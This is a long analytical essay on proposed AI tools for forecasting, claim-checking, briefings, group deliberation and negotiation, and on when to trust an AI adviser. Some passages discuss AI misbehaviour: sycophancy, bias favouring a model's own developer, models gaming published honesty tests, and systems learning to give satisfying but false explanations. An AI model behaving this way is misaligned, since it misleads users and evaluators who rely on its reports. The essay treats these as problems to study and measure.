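Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness describe a system that would let anyone get a forecast as easily as a web search. A user might ask, "How good will UK AI be in 2 years?" That question is too vague for an answer to be scored, so the system first turns it into questions with definite answers, such as whether a British company will have one of the world's ten best models. The user can help choose among them. For each question, the system finds similar past cases to get a starting probability, searches for what is different this time, and adjusts the probability. It then explains the result, including how the question it answered might differ from what the user meant to ask.

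That last step matters because the forecast can't determine what the user meant by "good". A country could have no top-ten model and still use AI in its hospitals better than any other country, and she may care about that instead.

How much to trust an AI forecast depends on how far ahead the predicted event is. Finnveden expects AI systems to learn to forecast the next day's news by writing questions, answering them, and marking the answers a day later, which gives them a huge amount of practice. Forecasts one to twelve months ahead provide less practice, but enough to compare styles of reasoning. Beyond a year, there are hardly any results to train on, so people would have to judge the reasoning themselves, using lessons from the shorter forecasts. He wants those lessons in a form people understand, such as "arguments from analogy work badly here", rather than an enormous prompt that gets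 good results without anyone knowing why. Many questions about superintelligence are both long-range and unprecedented, and Forethought concedes that past cases are least helpful for some of the most important questions.

Scenario planning on demand would explore what might happen under different choices. The user describes a situation and an action she might take. The system fills in missing details with her help and picks out the main actors, and AI models then play those actors in hundreds of simulations. Another model acts as "game master", deciding what effect each move has. The system then reports how often each outcome occurred across the runs and which events changed the outcome.

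Running a simulation hundreds of times averages out chance but does not correct a bias in the game master. If the game master underestimates how strongly a rival government reacts to sanctions, it will do so in every run, and a report that "the treaty held in 80% of simulations" will be too optimistic. Forethought suggests testing such systems on historical episodes and comparing them with forecasts of near-term events, but nobody can fully check a scenario about 2030 until then. The user therefore has to judge whether the simulated world resembles the real one, which requires some of the expertise the tool was meant to supply.

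Another proposal, automated open-source intelligence (analysis based on public information), would apply the same kind of analysis to current events. A reader could click on a news story about, say, a company's sudden support for regulation and get a page of possible motives with the evidence for each. The system would draw on a database of facts and earlier inferences about the people and organisations involved. However, plausible motives are easy to generate, and public evidence may never show which is right. Organisations that know about the tool would also have a new reason to be careful about what they reveal.

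### Checking claims

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) on collective epistemics describes tools for checking claims made by other people and AI systems. The most ambitious is provenance tracing, which would let a reader tap any claim to see where it came from. The system would split a document into separate claims and mark each one as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion. It would follow citations back to the original data and estimate the likely source where an author cites nothing. It would then score the reliability of each link in the chain from claim to source, checking for conflicts of interest and circular citations. A public database would store the results so that people could dispute individual links.

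Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier, but warns that errors build up when one AI judgement depends on another. If the system reads each link correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole ten-link chain right only about 60% of the time. Even with a perfect trace, the reader would still have to decide whether the original study supports the conclusion and whether there is contrary evidence that nobody in the chain cited.

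Reliability tracking applies the same idea to people and organisations. The system samples claims from someone's public statements and sorts them into facts, predictions and promises. It compares the facts with primary sources, the predictions with later events, and the promises with what the person did. It then rates them on each kind of claim, and perhaps on each subject. For vague statements, Forethought's best guess is to average over the plausible readings. If a pundit says that AI will "soon transform medicine", and the system gives 60% weight to a modest reading that came true and 40% to a dramatic one that did not, the claim scores 0.6.

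Speakers could improve their ratings by saying only dull, safe things or by deleting old mistakes, so Forethought suggests also tracking whether they say anything interesting and whether they delete statements. Users would have to decide whether a record on one subject carries over to another, since a chief executive with a perfect record on quarterly sales may be unable to predict when superintelligence will arrive.

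Rhetoric highlighting checks a text sentence by sentence. It identifies what the text claims or implies, looks up the cited works, and searches for loaded language, selective quotation and misleading statistics. It then ranks the problems by severity and underlines only those worth the reader's attention, with a one-line explanation of each. Forethought estimates that someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences to a page, gets through 600 sentences in that hour. Checking them with five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) per call would take 3 million tokens, which would cost at least $1 and possibly hundreds of dollars at December 2025 prices. That is too much for casual reading, which suggests that the first users could be writers or publishers, who could run the check once for all their readers. Readers would still have to judge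 the argument themselves, because the tone of a passage doesn't show whether it is right.

"Community notes for everything" would extend a feature of the social network X that lets users write notes correcting or adding context to posts. X shows a note if readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. In the extended version, AI would write notes for pages across the web and predict whether readers would approve of them, so that a correction could appear before a false claim spread. Forethought put the cost at one to ten cents for a post the length of a tweet. Even at ten cents, a note that 10,000 people read would cost a thousandth of a cent per reader. If political opponents agree that a note is helpful, that is a good sign that it is fair, though they can also share a mistaken belief.

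The remaining checking tool, "epistemic virtue evals", would test AI systems themselves, scoring them on qualities such as honesty about uncertainty. The results would go into league tables for journalists and other interested users. One method is to change a single detail that should not matter. For example, a tester describes the same safety lapse once at the model's own developer and once at a rival, and checks whether the model excuses one and condemns the other. Another test changes the user's apparent opinions to see whether the model flatters the user.

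For probabilities, the tests would use a proper scoring rule, which is a way of marking forecasts that makes honesty the best policy. The Brier score is a well-known example. A forecast of probability $p$ gets a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it does not. If a model's best estimate is 70%, then reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of

$$0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$$

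If a model believes an event is 70% likely, reporting 90% instead raises its expected Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, from 0.21 to 0.25. Forethought proposes a "pedantic mode" in which a model avoids statements that a careful reader could take to mean something false, and a benchmark that would list the possible readings of a model's statements and check each one. Developers might train models to do well on a published test without making them more honest in general, so the plan is to vary the tests from time to time.

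Forethought expects these tools to help mainly by influencing the people who make claims. If lying becomes easy to detect, fewer people will lie, so even readers who never use the tools will get better information. A commenter under a later Forethought piece agreed that checking claims is most of the technical job but thought motivation might be the larger problem. They argued that people who feel threatened often care more about showing loyalty to their side than about being accurate, and that no tool can help someone who doesn't want to know. Forethought partly accepts this, saying that most people won't seek the tools out. It hopes to get them built into browsers and social networks, or to have experts pass on the results to the public, as they do with weather satellite data.

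### Recommending, and a minister's briefing

The tools that make recommendations belong to a group called "angels-on-the-shoulder" in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a self-described rough research note. An aligned recommender system, for example, would choose items for someone's news feed based on what the person would think worthwhile a few days later, instead of what keeps them scrolling. For strategy, the most important tool in the group is the "deep briefing", which would do the work of an expert chief of staff. Forethought does not want people to hand over their decisions entirely, because humanity could gradually lose its influence over events, and it presents briefings as a way for people to stay in charge.

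Whether a briefing achieves that depends on choices the reader never sees. In a hypothetical case, a technology minister has until Friday to decide whether an AI company may let its systems run experiments on new models for six months without a human approving each experiment.

The briefing system first prompts the minister for her priorities, and she answers that she worries about accidents and about falling behind other countries. It then reads her email and the ministry's files and searches for background. The company's safety reports are public, long and well organised, while its former employees have described their concerns in private letters and a few court filings. The system finds all the reports and one of the filings. This material contains nothing false, but it already favours the company.

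Next it looks for precedents. Records from similar projects cover 150 months of operation and include three serious accidents, or 2% a month. They also include six cases in which staff stopped an accident just in time. If those count, the rate is 6% a month. Assuming that each month carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one incident in six months is

$$1 - 0.98^6 \approx 11\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1 - 0.94^6 \approx 31\%$$

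There is a good argument for the higher figure, since the new project would have no staff to approve each experiment and perhaps stop an accident in time. But the system has to use one definition unless it is designed to show both, and the minister may not know that another was available.

The system then generates options and tests them for weaknesses. It considers a two-month trial with outside inspectors, predicts that the company would refuse, and leaves it out. The minister might have made the company accept by threatening to withhold other permits. Her final page lists approval, refusal, and approval with monthly reports.

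Wording also affects how the same risk looks. The system could describe it as a 2% chance of a serious accident each month, an 11% chance of one during the trial, or an 89% chance that nothing serious goes wrong during the trial. The third probably makes approval sound like the safe choice.

Forethought's design partly protects against all this. The system should present the central trade-offs in several ways and mark which points are uncertain, and the minister can expand any section or rerun the analysis with different assumptions. The figure will rise from 11% to 31% if the system counts the near misses, but it will do so only if she thinks to ask. Provenance tracing would confirm that the three accidents came from real records, but it would not reveal the letters that the system never found. She would need another source for those, such as an official who has spoken to the company's former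 employees.

She still has to decide how much risk the research is worth, and whether she has seen enough of the evidence and the options to decide at all. The second question is harder because a good briefing makes it seem unnecessary to ask. Even without recommending anything, the system could have settled the outcome by choosing the definition and leaving out an option.

### Intervening in what people do

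Forethought describes a reflection tool, an AI coach that would help users examine their own thinking. It would build a profile of the user, store it encrypted on the user's device, and agree with them on the kind of help they want. It would let the user do most of the talking, but would repeat something back, ask a probing question or challenge a claim where this seemed useful. With permission, it could watch for signs of emotion on video. It would refer anyone in a mental-health crisis to expert help.

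Someone considering a job in another city might call it "the sensible choice" three times, and the coach might ask who would think less of her if she turned it down. She would then have to work out whether she wants the job or only thinks she should want it. The coach is meant to help her think clearly without telling her what to do, although a well-chosen question can lead someone to an answer. Forethought also notes that some of the people who would benefit most from such a tool are among the least likely to use it, and that this could be a serious problem if they run governments or AI companies.

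A "guardian angel", which Forethought elsewhere calls a guardian coach, would run alongside email, documents and other software and act without being prompted. It would track what the user is writing, to whom, and under what time pressure. Some detectors would look for legal, financial, ethical and personal risks, and others for signs that the user is tired, hurried or upset. In most cases the system would do nothing. For a minor risk it might add a faint visual cue, and for a larger one it might ask a question or give a full warning. Users could also let it alert somebody they trust. Each warning would come with alternatives, such as rewriting the message or leaving it until morning.

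The guardian coach is meant to favour the choices people will later endorse over their momentary impulses. A person's later opinion is not always the better one, though relying on it seems reasonable for an angry email. A civil servant about to report her minister for misconduct may be tired, upset and likely to regret it, and still be right to do it. If the coach persuades her to wait and she is glad a month later, her gratitude is weak evidence that the advice was good, because the coach's success is measured by an opinion it helped to form. She would also need to judge which values the coach is protecting, and whether it should interrupt her at all, just after it has told her that her judgement is impaired.

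Forethought acknowledges that the same technology has "fallen angel" versions that constrain or manipulate people. The difference may not be obvious to users. It would help if they could change the settings, see why a warning appeared and switch the system off, but an employer that installs the system might not allow this.

### What the designers worry about

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026) covers both the hopes for these tools and the ways AI could worsen people's understanding. Some dangers come from deliberate propaganda or surveillance, but others could arise from tools that people build and use with good intentions.

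It is often hard to say what good reasoning looks like, so people may underuse good tools or rely dangerously on bad ones. They could also come to trust an early tool so much that a better one cannot replace it. Some tools may not track the truth at all, in ways that nobody can detect. People who leave their thinking to AI may also lose the ability to think critically, which they need to notice these other problems.

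Forethought emphasises that such effects can reinforce themselves. People with good information are better at recognising good sources, while cults keep their members by cutting them off from anyone who might correct them. AI could strengthen both effects, because text that models write today becomes training data for later ones. In the past, keeping a population misinformed took many willing helpers, and people gradually learned to see through new forms of deception. AI could do the helpers' work cheaply and change the methods faster than people adapt. Forethought therefore thinks public understanding could well become much better or much worse than it has ever been, and does not predict which.

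Forethought considers a world "where human reasoning still matters", but it expects that the outcome will eventually depend more and more on how well AI systems reason. On that view, tools that improve human judgement are most valuable in the years before then, when people are choosing which AI systems to build and trust. In 2024, Finnveden described a related problem. Until now, people and groups have needed fairly accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence. If AI makes all the decisions that matter, their beliefs could become much less accurate without their losing any power.

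### When AI builds the tools

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) discusses what happens once AI does most of the work of developing these tools. About two years earlier, the main obstacle was that the underlying models were not good enough. By early 2026, Forethought believed that several useful tools were feasible but that nobody had put in the effort to build them. As AI takes over research and software development, building them will require less human effort, and anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. The hard part will then be getting people to trust the right tools and making sure the tools are accurate on questions whose answers are hard to verify.

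Forecasting is the easiest case because forecasts can be checked against events. An automated developer can use the results to improve the system, and a public record can earn trust. A tool that judges what is misinformation is riskier, because whoever controls a widely trusted one has enormous influence. Building a good one used to require editorial judgement and knowledge of the subject, and Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of both. If computing power can replace them, irresponsible organisations can build one just as easily.

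Forethought worries most about conceptual research. If a developer trains a system on explanations that people find helpful, the system may learn to produce satisfying explanations whether or not they are correct. Forethought calls the general problem "epistemic misalignment", and it can arise without any AI system seeking power. For example, people who followed a subtly mistaken theory of digital consciousness might leave the universe to machines that feel nothing, or mistreat machines that do feel. An AI used to check the work could have the same problem, and its errors could grow from one round to the next. Human judges could provide an outside check, but they become relatively more expensive as everything else is automated.

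Forethought does not claim to have a solution, but it recommends recording how good researchers reason, so that later systems can learn from better material, and making tools open enough for outsiders to audit. Organisations with good incentives but little money could focus on testing other people's tools, which may cost less than building their own.

Forethought also wants people to start using some tools early, even before they are very good. Early adoption could entrench a poor tool, but Forethought replies that some tool will have the first-mover advantage anyway, and that it would be worse if only people who don't worry about this risk competed for it. The reply is reasonable, but any developer could make it, including one whose tool deserves no trust. It would be much more persuasive for a tool that outsiders can inspect and users can easily stop using.

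### The tools people can use in late 2026

Parts of the programme already work. "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reported that the best AI forecasting bots statistically tied with a team of professionals on questions from May to August 2026. AI-written community notes have appeared on X, where human readers still decide which ones everybody sees. Elicit makes a research tool for scientific literature. Its *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, from an October 2025 talk by its chief executive, describes an unfinished version of the tool answering a question about California leaving the United States. The tool produced a table of possible outcomes with probabilities, consequences and timelines, and users could click on an entry to see the quotation behind it, which combines simple forms of scenario planning and provenance tracing.

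The published accounts of most of the other tools date from between October 2025 and early 2026, and some of the work has probably advanced since.

| Tool | What exists | What remains a design |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting on demand | Bots that compete with professionals | Reliable answers to any question, with warnings where the system is weak |
| Scenario planning | Prototypes that list outcomes and evidence | Large simulations with a proven record |
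| Provenance tracing | Links from answers to quotations in some research tools | A shared map of sources for claims anywhere on the web |
| Reliability tracking | Early prototypes | Ratings that the public widely uses and trusts |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Early versions of the analysis | Smooth, affordable highlighting as people read |
| Epistemic virtue tests | First efforts by a few groups | A regular public comparison covering all the qualities |
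| Briefings and reflection | General chatbots that many people use this way | Specialised tools that know the user's full situation |
| Guardian coach | No finished product among the published examples | A system accurate enough to leave running all day |

Much of the early development of these tools has come through the Future of Life Foundation. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* ran for 12 weeks from July to October 2025 and, according to the announcement, offered participants $25,000 to $50,000 to develop pilot projects on reasoning and coordination. Someone involved wrote in Forethought's newsletter in early 2026 that several of the projects were continuing, some with the foundation's support, and that the foundation had not decided whether to run the programme again. When asked whether people would trust the underlying models not to be subtly biased, the same person replied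 that some applications might still be waiting on that, and that the developers would partly find out as they went.

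## AI in group deliberation and negotiation

Even a well-briefed minister has to reach agreement with colleagues, opponents and other governments. AI could help by drafting a position that a group can share, by advising every party, or by bargaining on each party's behalf. The largest experiments have been on drafting. Advising every party is the most ambitious idea, because its proponent hopes it could prevent an intelligence explosion.

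### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in the UK. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. It works like a human mediator who meets each side in private and then proposes something they might all accept.

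A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each member privately writes a short opinion. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements. A second, smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system treats these predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner, using a ranked-choice method that keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. It repeats this process to produce several statements, which the members themselves then rank. They write criticisms of the top statement, the system drafts revised versions, and they rank those too. Finally, they choose between the best original and the best revision. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

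The researchers compared the system with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and picking one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators were amateurs, and professionals might have done better. The experiment also left out the round of criticism, so it compared only first drafts.

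The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided. Their index subtracts the percentage of members on one side of an issue from the percentage on the other, so a four-to-one split scores 60 and a three-to-two split scores 20. The index rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five can move it by 40 points, so the rise is roughly equivalent to one extra person joining the majority in one in five discussions. In a separate test, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and the index did not change, so mediation seems to have an effect that reading other people's views does not. But an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, so the machine's main advantage may be that it takes seconds instead of minutes.

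Dissenters kept some influence. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and by the researchers' measure its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Agreement also rose in an online citizens' assembly that the team ran in 2023, where 200 people chosen to represent the UK population met for an hour a week over three weeks. However, the assembly had no expert witnesses, and the machine does not check facts, so its statements can be ill-informed if the group is.

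These are early results from a language model that was already old when the paper came out. The researchers were testing their own system, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Whether agreement is the right goal

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several 2025 critiques of the Habermas Machine. Volpe argued that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around consensus, so a system built to maximise endorsement may conflict with the free communication he valued. Palomo Hernández pointed out that the training data, the target and the voting rule all build in a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation.

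Tessler and several of the original team partly answer this in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). They define "common ground" as whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. A group could therefore find common ground by agreeing on exactly where it disagrees. This makes the goal less objectionable, but the machine still picks statements by predicted approval, and people may approve of a statement because it is vague.

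*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of producing a group statement across ten debates and found signs of this problem. The method that AI judges rated most representative scored only about 2 out of 5 for giving policymakers something to act on. Asking a model to be specific produced more usable statements, but the two judges disagreed sharply about how well those represented the participants. A group that wants to act may therefore have to accept less agreement.

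### Good advice for everybody

Ben Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, has a different hope for AI: if everyone had a good enough adviser, they might reach the same conclusion and know that others had too. Forethought credits him with comments on its own coordination proposals, but he wrote this essay in a personal capacity. It has three premises:

1. People have AI advisers that they trust and turn to.
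2. The trust is deserved, because the advisers consistently use reliable methods to find out what is true and avoid deceiving themselves.
3. The advisers have enough in common that different advisers, and people, can trust one another's reasoning.

Goldhaber concludes that the advisers would warn against an intelligence explosion if and only if it is dangerous, and that humanity could coordinate around the warning. He insists that nobody should build the warning into the advisers, because people would then have no reason to trust it.

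The third premise is meant to produce common knowledge, which means that everybody knows something, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. In one of his scenarios, a woman learns from her adviser that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would probably harm her. She can infer that people all over the world are hearing the same thing, and they can infer it too. People who might each have thought opposition hopeless then join a worldwide demand to stop. In his other scenario, governments receive equally good strategic advice and find agreements that make them all safer.

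Goldhaber suggests that if advisers use good methods, they might also use the same ones. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same prior probabilities and their conclusions are common knowledge. But real advisers are not perfectly rational and may start from different assumptions, so Goldhaber treats good methods and shared methods as separate premises.

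One of his six reasons for scepticism, "truth-washing", affects the first premise. Many developers will advertise their AI as truthful, and the public may be unable to tell which claims are accurate. People might then trust their advisers, as the premise requires, even when those advisers are untruthful.

Three more problems threaten the second premise. The advice may be too hard to validate, especially on something as unprecedented as an intelligence explosion. The advisers may also be biased, since the companies that train them could lose a great deal from a warning. In his follow-up, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, Goldhaber expects developers to be tempted to train away any concerns their models have about AI development. And wise advisers may take longer to build than merely clever ones. Finnveden and Ord share this last worry. A commenter on the follow-up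 added that there is little data on strategy for AI to learn from, and that making AI learn more from less data could also speed up the progress that the advisers are supposed to warn about.

Sycophancy undermines the third premise, because advisers that tell people what they want to hear will tell different people different things. A bias common to all advisers would leave the premise intact but help everyone coordinate on a mistake, so the value of shared methods depends on how good the methods are.

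The remaining objection, disempowerment, applies even if all three premises are true. Goldhaber worries that people who start relying on advisers could gradually lose their power to decide. If everyone stopped AI development merely because their advisers recommended it, the outcome might be excellent, but people would have deferred on one of the most important choices they ever faced.

### When the same advice is not enough

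There is also a gap between agreeing about a danger and acting on it. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to pause AI development or race ahead, and that each values the outcomes as follows:

| | The other country pauses | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If a country thinks the other will pause with probability $p$, pausing is worth $3p$ to it and racing is worth $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$. It should pause if $p$ is above one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Goldhaber's proposal works well here because common knowledge of the danger gives each country a reason to expect the other to pause.

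Now suppose a country values racing alone at 4 instead of 2. Racing is then worth $4p + (1-p) = 1 + 3p$, which is always more than $3p$. If both countries have these payoffs, they are in a prisoner's dilemma: each will race whatever it expects the other to do, although both would rather pause together than race together. Goldhaber recognises this danger in his follow-up. He fears that some groups will listen to cautious models while others race, and to prevent this he suggests institutions such as structured debate to bring the models' views together.

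But the same thing can happen when all the advisers agree on the facts. A government that cares enough about dominance might value a solo lead at 4 even after hearing an honest account of the risk, and a loyal adviser might tell it that racing serves its aims. Such a government needs assurance that it cannot gain by cheating. Goldhaber mentions hardware and institutions that could make peaceful behaviour verifiable, and his conclusion depends heavily on them.

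### Checking that the other side keeps its word

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) describes an AI auditor that two organisations hire jointly. They agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor goes through all of one side's data, asks for anything important that seems to be missing, and reports its conclusions to both sides, including how good its access was. The data is then deleted from the auditor's servers. A government could use such an auditor to learn whether a rival was training a forbidden model without learning how the rival's other models work.

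Inspection does not have to be perfect to change the incentives. Suppose an auditor catches a secret racer with probability $d$, and that the other country then starts racing too, so that both end up with 1. Against a country that pauses, cheating is now worth

$$4(1-d) + d = 4 - 3d$$

When $d$ is above one third, this is less than the 3 from pausing. The auditor would have to be much better if the prize for cheating were bigger, or if the other country could not close the lead after discovering it.

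Forethought considers this kind of auditing the least achievable of its six main coordination tools. The inspected side could forge records or hide a data centre, and both sides need to know that the auditor is unbiased and cannot leak information. The more ambitious versions include hardware that gives both sides reason to trust the software the auditor is running, and perhaps robots that visit offices and interview employees. Forethought would start with easier jobs, such as financial audits.

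### Negotiating for each party

The same sketches cover automated negotiation. A person tells an AI delegate what she wants, and the delegate asks about anything important it is unsure of. The delegates then communicate through a neutral mediating system, which can receive confidential information from each side without passing it on. The mediating system searches for a deal that everyone will like, and each delegate takes the proposal back to the person it represents and explains the trade-offs.

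However, people can gain by lying to the mediator. Suppose a seller would accept anything over £40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to £60. A mediator that splits the difference sets the price at £50. If the buyer claims a limit of £50, the price falls to £45. If the seller also lies and claims to need £56, the mediator finds no possible deal, although both would have gained from a price between £40 and £60. Forethought acknowledges that theorems in economics rule out a complete solution. It hopes to design mediators for which lying rarely helps, or for which people cannot easily work out when it would.

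A mediator can also come in after the bargaining is over. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, an AI system then interviewed each side confidentially and proposed a replacement deal, which took effect only if both accepted. Once the price is settled, a buyer can safely admit to needing the domain urgently, which they would have hidden during the bargaining. Pairs adopted the new deal 87% of the time, and it usually kept the price and added other terms. People who had the AI's help also rated their satisfaction 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale.

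The control group kept its original deals and got no second chance, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from AI and how much from a second chance. Participants were also told that they were not competing with each other for their bonuses, which is seldom true of rivals. They still kept considerable control, because they could compare the AI's deal with their own and either party could refuse it.

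*Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports a bargaining experiment in which people could use an AI that recommended moves (the adviser), one that commented on moves they had already drafted, or one that acted for them (the delegate). According to Yang and Nyarko's summary, participants preferred the adviser but did better with the delegate. Speed may explain part of the difference in performance, because waiting for the adviser used up time that people needed to read its recommendations, while the delegate traded directly.

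Real delegates may also differ in ability. In simulated consumer markets, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that users with weaker agents lost significant amounts of money to those with stronger ones. Such a gap would matter much more in treaty negotiations. A government with a weaker agent could consent to a deal it would have rejected with a better one, and it might never find out.

### Tools for cooperation and for conspiracy

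Researchers at Forethought worry that the same tools would help people cooperate for bad ends. Companies could use them to fix prices, AI developers could collude against the rest of society, and a small group could plan a coup. Plotters have trouble finding one another and making sure nobody informs on them. A confidential auditor that verifies everyone's loyalty would make both easier, just as it would help two countries keep a treaty.

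Forethought replies that the benefits are very large, that somebody will build the tools anyway, and that early work can influence which versions people adopt. It also expects some applications, such as openly conducted group facilitation, to be hard to misuse. That is plausible for tools that work in public, but the auditor is attractive mainly because it keeps secrets. If somebody will build them anyway, that is a reason to work on safeguards, but a much weaker reason to build the tools sooner. Forethought itself says it is an open question which versions, if any, are robustly good.

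### Exchanging reasons and consulting the same source

Suppose 90% of a town's voters support a new flood barrier. In one case, they have argued about it for a month, and a farmer who knows where the water comes in has persuaded the others to change its planned location. In another, each voter has asked an AI system at home, and all the systems gave the same answer for the same reasons.

Each voter in the second version may have judged the reasons carefully and found them convincing, so the voters have not necessarily deferred. But they did not deliberate together, because nothing that one of them knew affected what the others thought. The farmer's knowledge had no effect on the vote, but a different answer from the systems would probably have changed it. The size of the majority also adds little evidence that the barrier is a good idea, since the voters all relied on much the same source.

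By this standard, the Habermas Machine supports a limited kind of deliberation. Participants' reasons reach the rest of the group because the system drafts its statements from their opinions and revises them in response to their criticisms. But participants never answer one another directly, and the system determines which reasons the statements include. In the citizens' assembly, separate groups moved in the same direction on five of nine questions. Tessler and colleagues think this reflects genuine deliberation, and they found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the direction people moved. But the estimated link was positive, and the sample was small enough that the test could have missed a modest influence.

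Habermolt, a platform that Low and colleagues built, shows how a common source can influence a debate even when everybody has a separate representative. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them, keeps notes on their views, and joins debates while they are away. Opinions that the agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745 (the maximum is 1), compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Opinions from agents hosted elsewhere, which presumably ran on a wider range of models, were just as similar. The size of the gap between 0.745 and 0.649 is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. Low and colleagues suspect that the models' own views were replacing what the agents knew about their users.

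Users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the platform's own agents revised one. An agent can take part in a debate without its user learning anything from it, and Low and colleagues also ask whether delegation loses one of the main benefits of deliberation, that people change their minds when they hear each other's reasons.

People who receive the same advice can still discuss it. The townspeople could read the systems' analysis before a public meeting, much as members of a citizens' assembly hear from experts, and the farmer could then explain what it had missed. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool with a related aim, which uses AI characters based on real people's views to help users practise finding consensus. Goldhaber's argument requires only coordination, so a pause in AI development could work even if nobody had debated it.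 The lack of debate would matter if the advisers were wrong, because people who had only consulted them would not have had the chance to tell each other what the advisers had overlooked.

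## Trusting an adviser whose reasoning one cannot check

The farmer could correct the town's AI systems because he knew something they had missed. On many questions that people hope to leave to superintelligence, nobody will know better than the adviser, and people will have to decide whether to believe its answer when they cannot follow its reasoning. They already do this with doctors and engineers, and philosophers have studied when such trust is reasonable.

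### Choosing an expert without being one

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can choose sensibly between two experts who disagree. The puzzle goes back to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman calls a claim esoteric if only specialists can assess it and exoteric if anyone can. The layperson has to work from exoteric evidence, and Goldman considers five kinds: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals (including credentials) by people qualified to judge expertise, signs of bias, and track records.

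A layperson may be able to follow an expert's argument and see that it supports the conclusion, but this seldom works when only experts can judge most of the premises. She can also watch how two experts handle objections. If one answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman warns that speed and smoothness are risky guides, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can be quick and smooth without knowing much.

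In Goldman's account, a layperson infers someone's expertise from how well they argue, and infers from that expertise that their conclusion is probably true. A superintelligence would always have an answer to human opponents, and its expertise would not be in doubt. The layperson could still doubt that it was telling the truth, because a system that able could presumably defend a false answer as fluently as a true one.

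Credentials have a similar weakness. A medical board can certify a surgeon because its members know surgery, but no human board could examine a superintelligence on its most advanced work. People could test it on questions whose answers they know and ask other AI systems to assess the rest, but they would then have to decide whether to trust those systems.

Evidence of bias is often the easiest kind for a layperson to find. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A patient can use that fact without knowing any oncology. Similarly, someone using an AI adviser can find out which company built it and what that company stands to gain, and so can be suspicious when the model advises against regulating the company. But they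 can't look up the model's own goals. Goldman also thinks a bias that runs through a whole field is much harder for outsiders to notice. AI advisers may share such a bias, because the companies that build them use similar methods and much of the same data.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence about whom to trust, because a claim that is esoteric (only specialists can judge it) can become exoteric (anyone can judge it). Only a specialist can say today whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that she knows something they don't. This would work for a superintelligence too, provided that its claims become checkable before people have to rely on it.

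### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Someone who has good grounds to trust an adviser must still decide what to do with her own opinion. Linda Zagzebski argued in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that the authority's judgement should replace it. On this view, called preemptionism, a patient who recognises her doctor as an authority should set her own hunches aside rather than weigh them alongside the diagnosis. The argument, which draws on Joseph Raz's work on political authority, is that if the doctor is right more often than she is, mixing in her own judgement will only make her less accurate.

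The rival "total evidence" view treats the doctor's judgement as one very strong piece of evidence among others. A small calculation shows how much is at stake. Suppose an adviser is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions and the user is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, either the adviser is right and the user wrong, which has a probability of $0.95 \times 0.30 = 0.285$, or the reverse, at $0.05 \times 0.70 = 0.035$. The adviser is therefore right in

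$$\frac{0.285}{0.285 + 0.035} \approx 89\%$$

of disagreements. When they agree, they are right about 98% of the time. A preemptionist would be 95% confident in both cases. Both views tell the user to side with the adviser, but they could lead to different actions if she wanted, say, 92% confidence before doing something irreversible.

If an adviser is right 99.9% of the time, the user's disagreement would lower the probability that it is right only to about 99.8%. The disagreement therefore matters less as the adviser gets better, as long as the user has no information that the adviser lacks and has good reason to believe the 99.9% figure.

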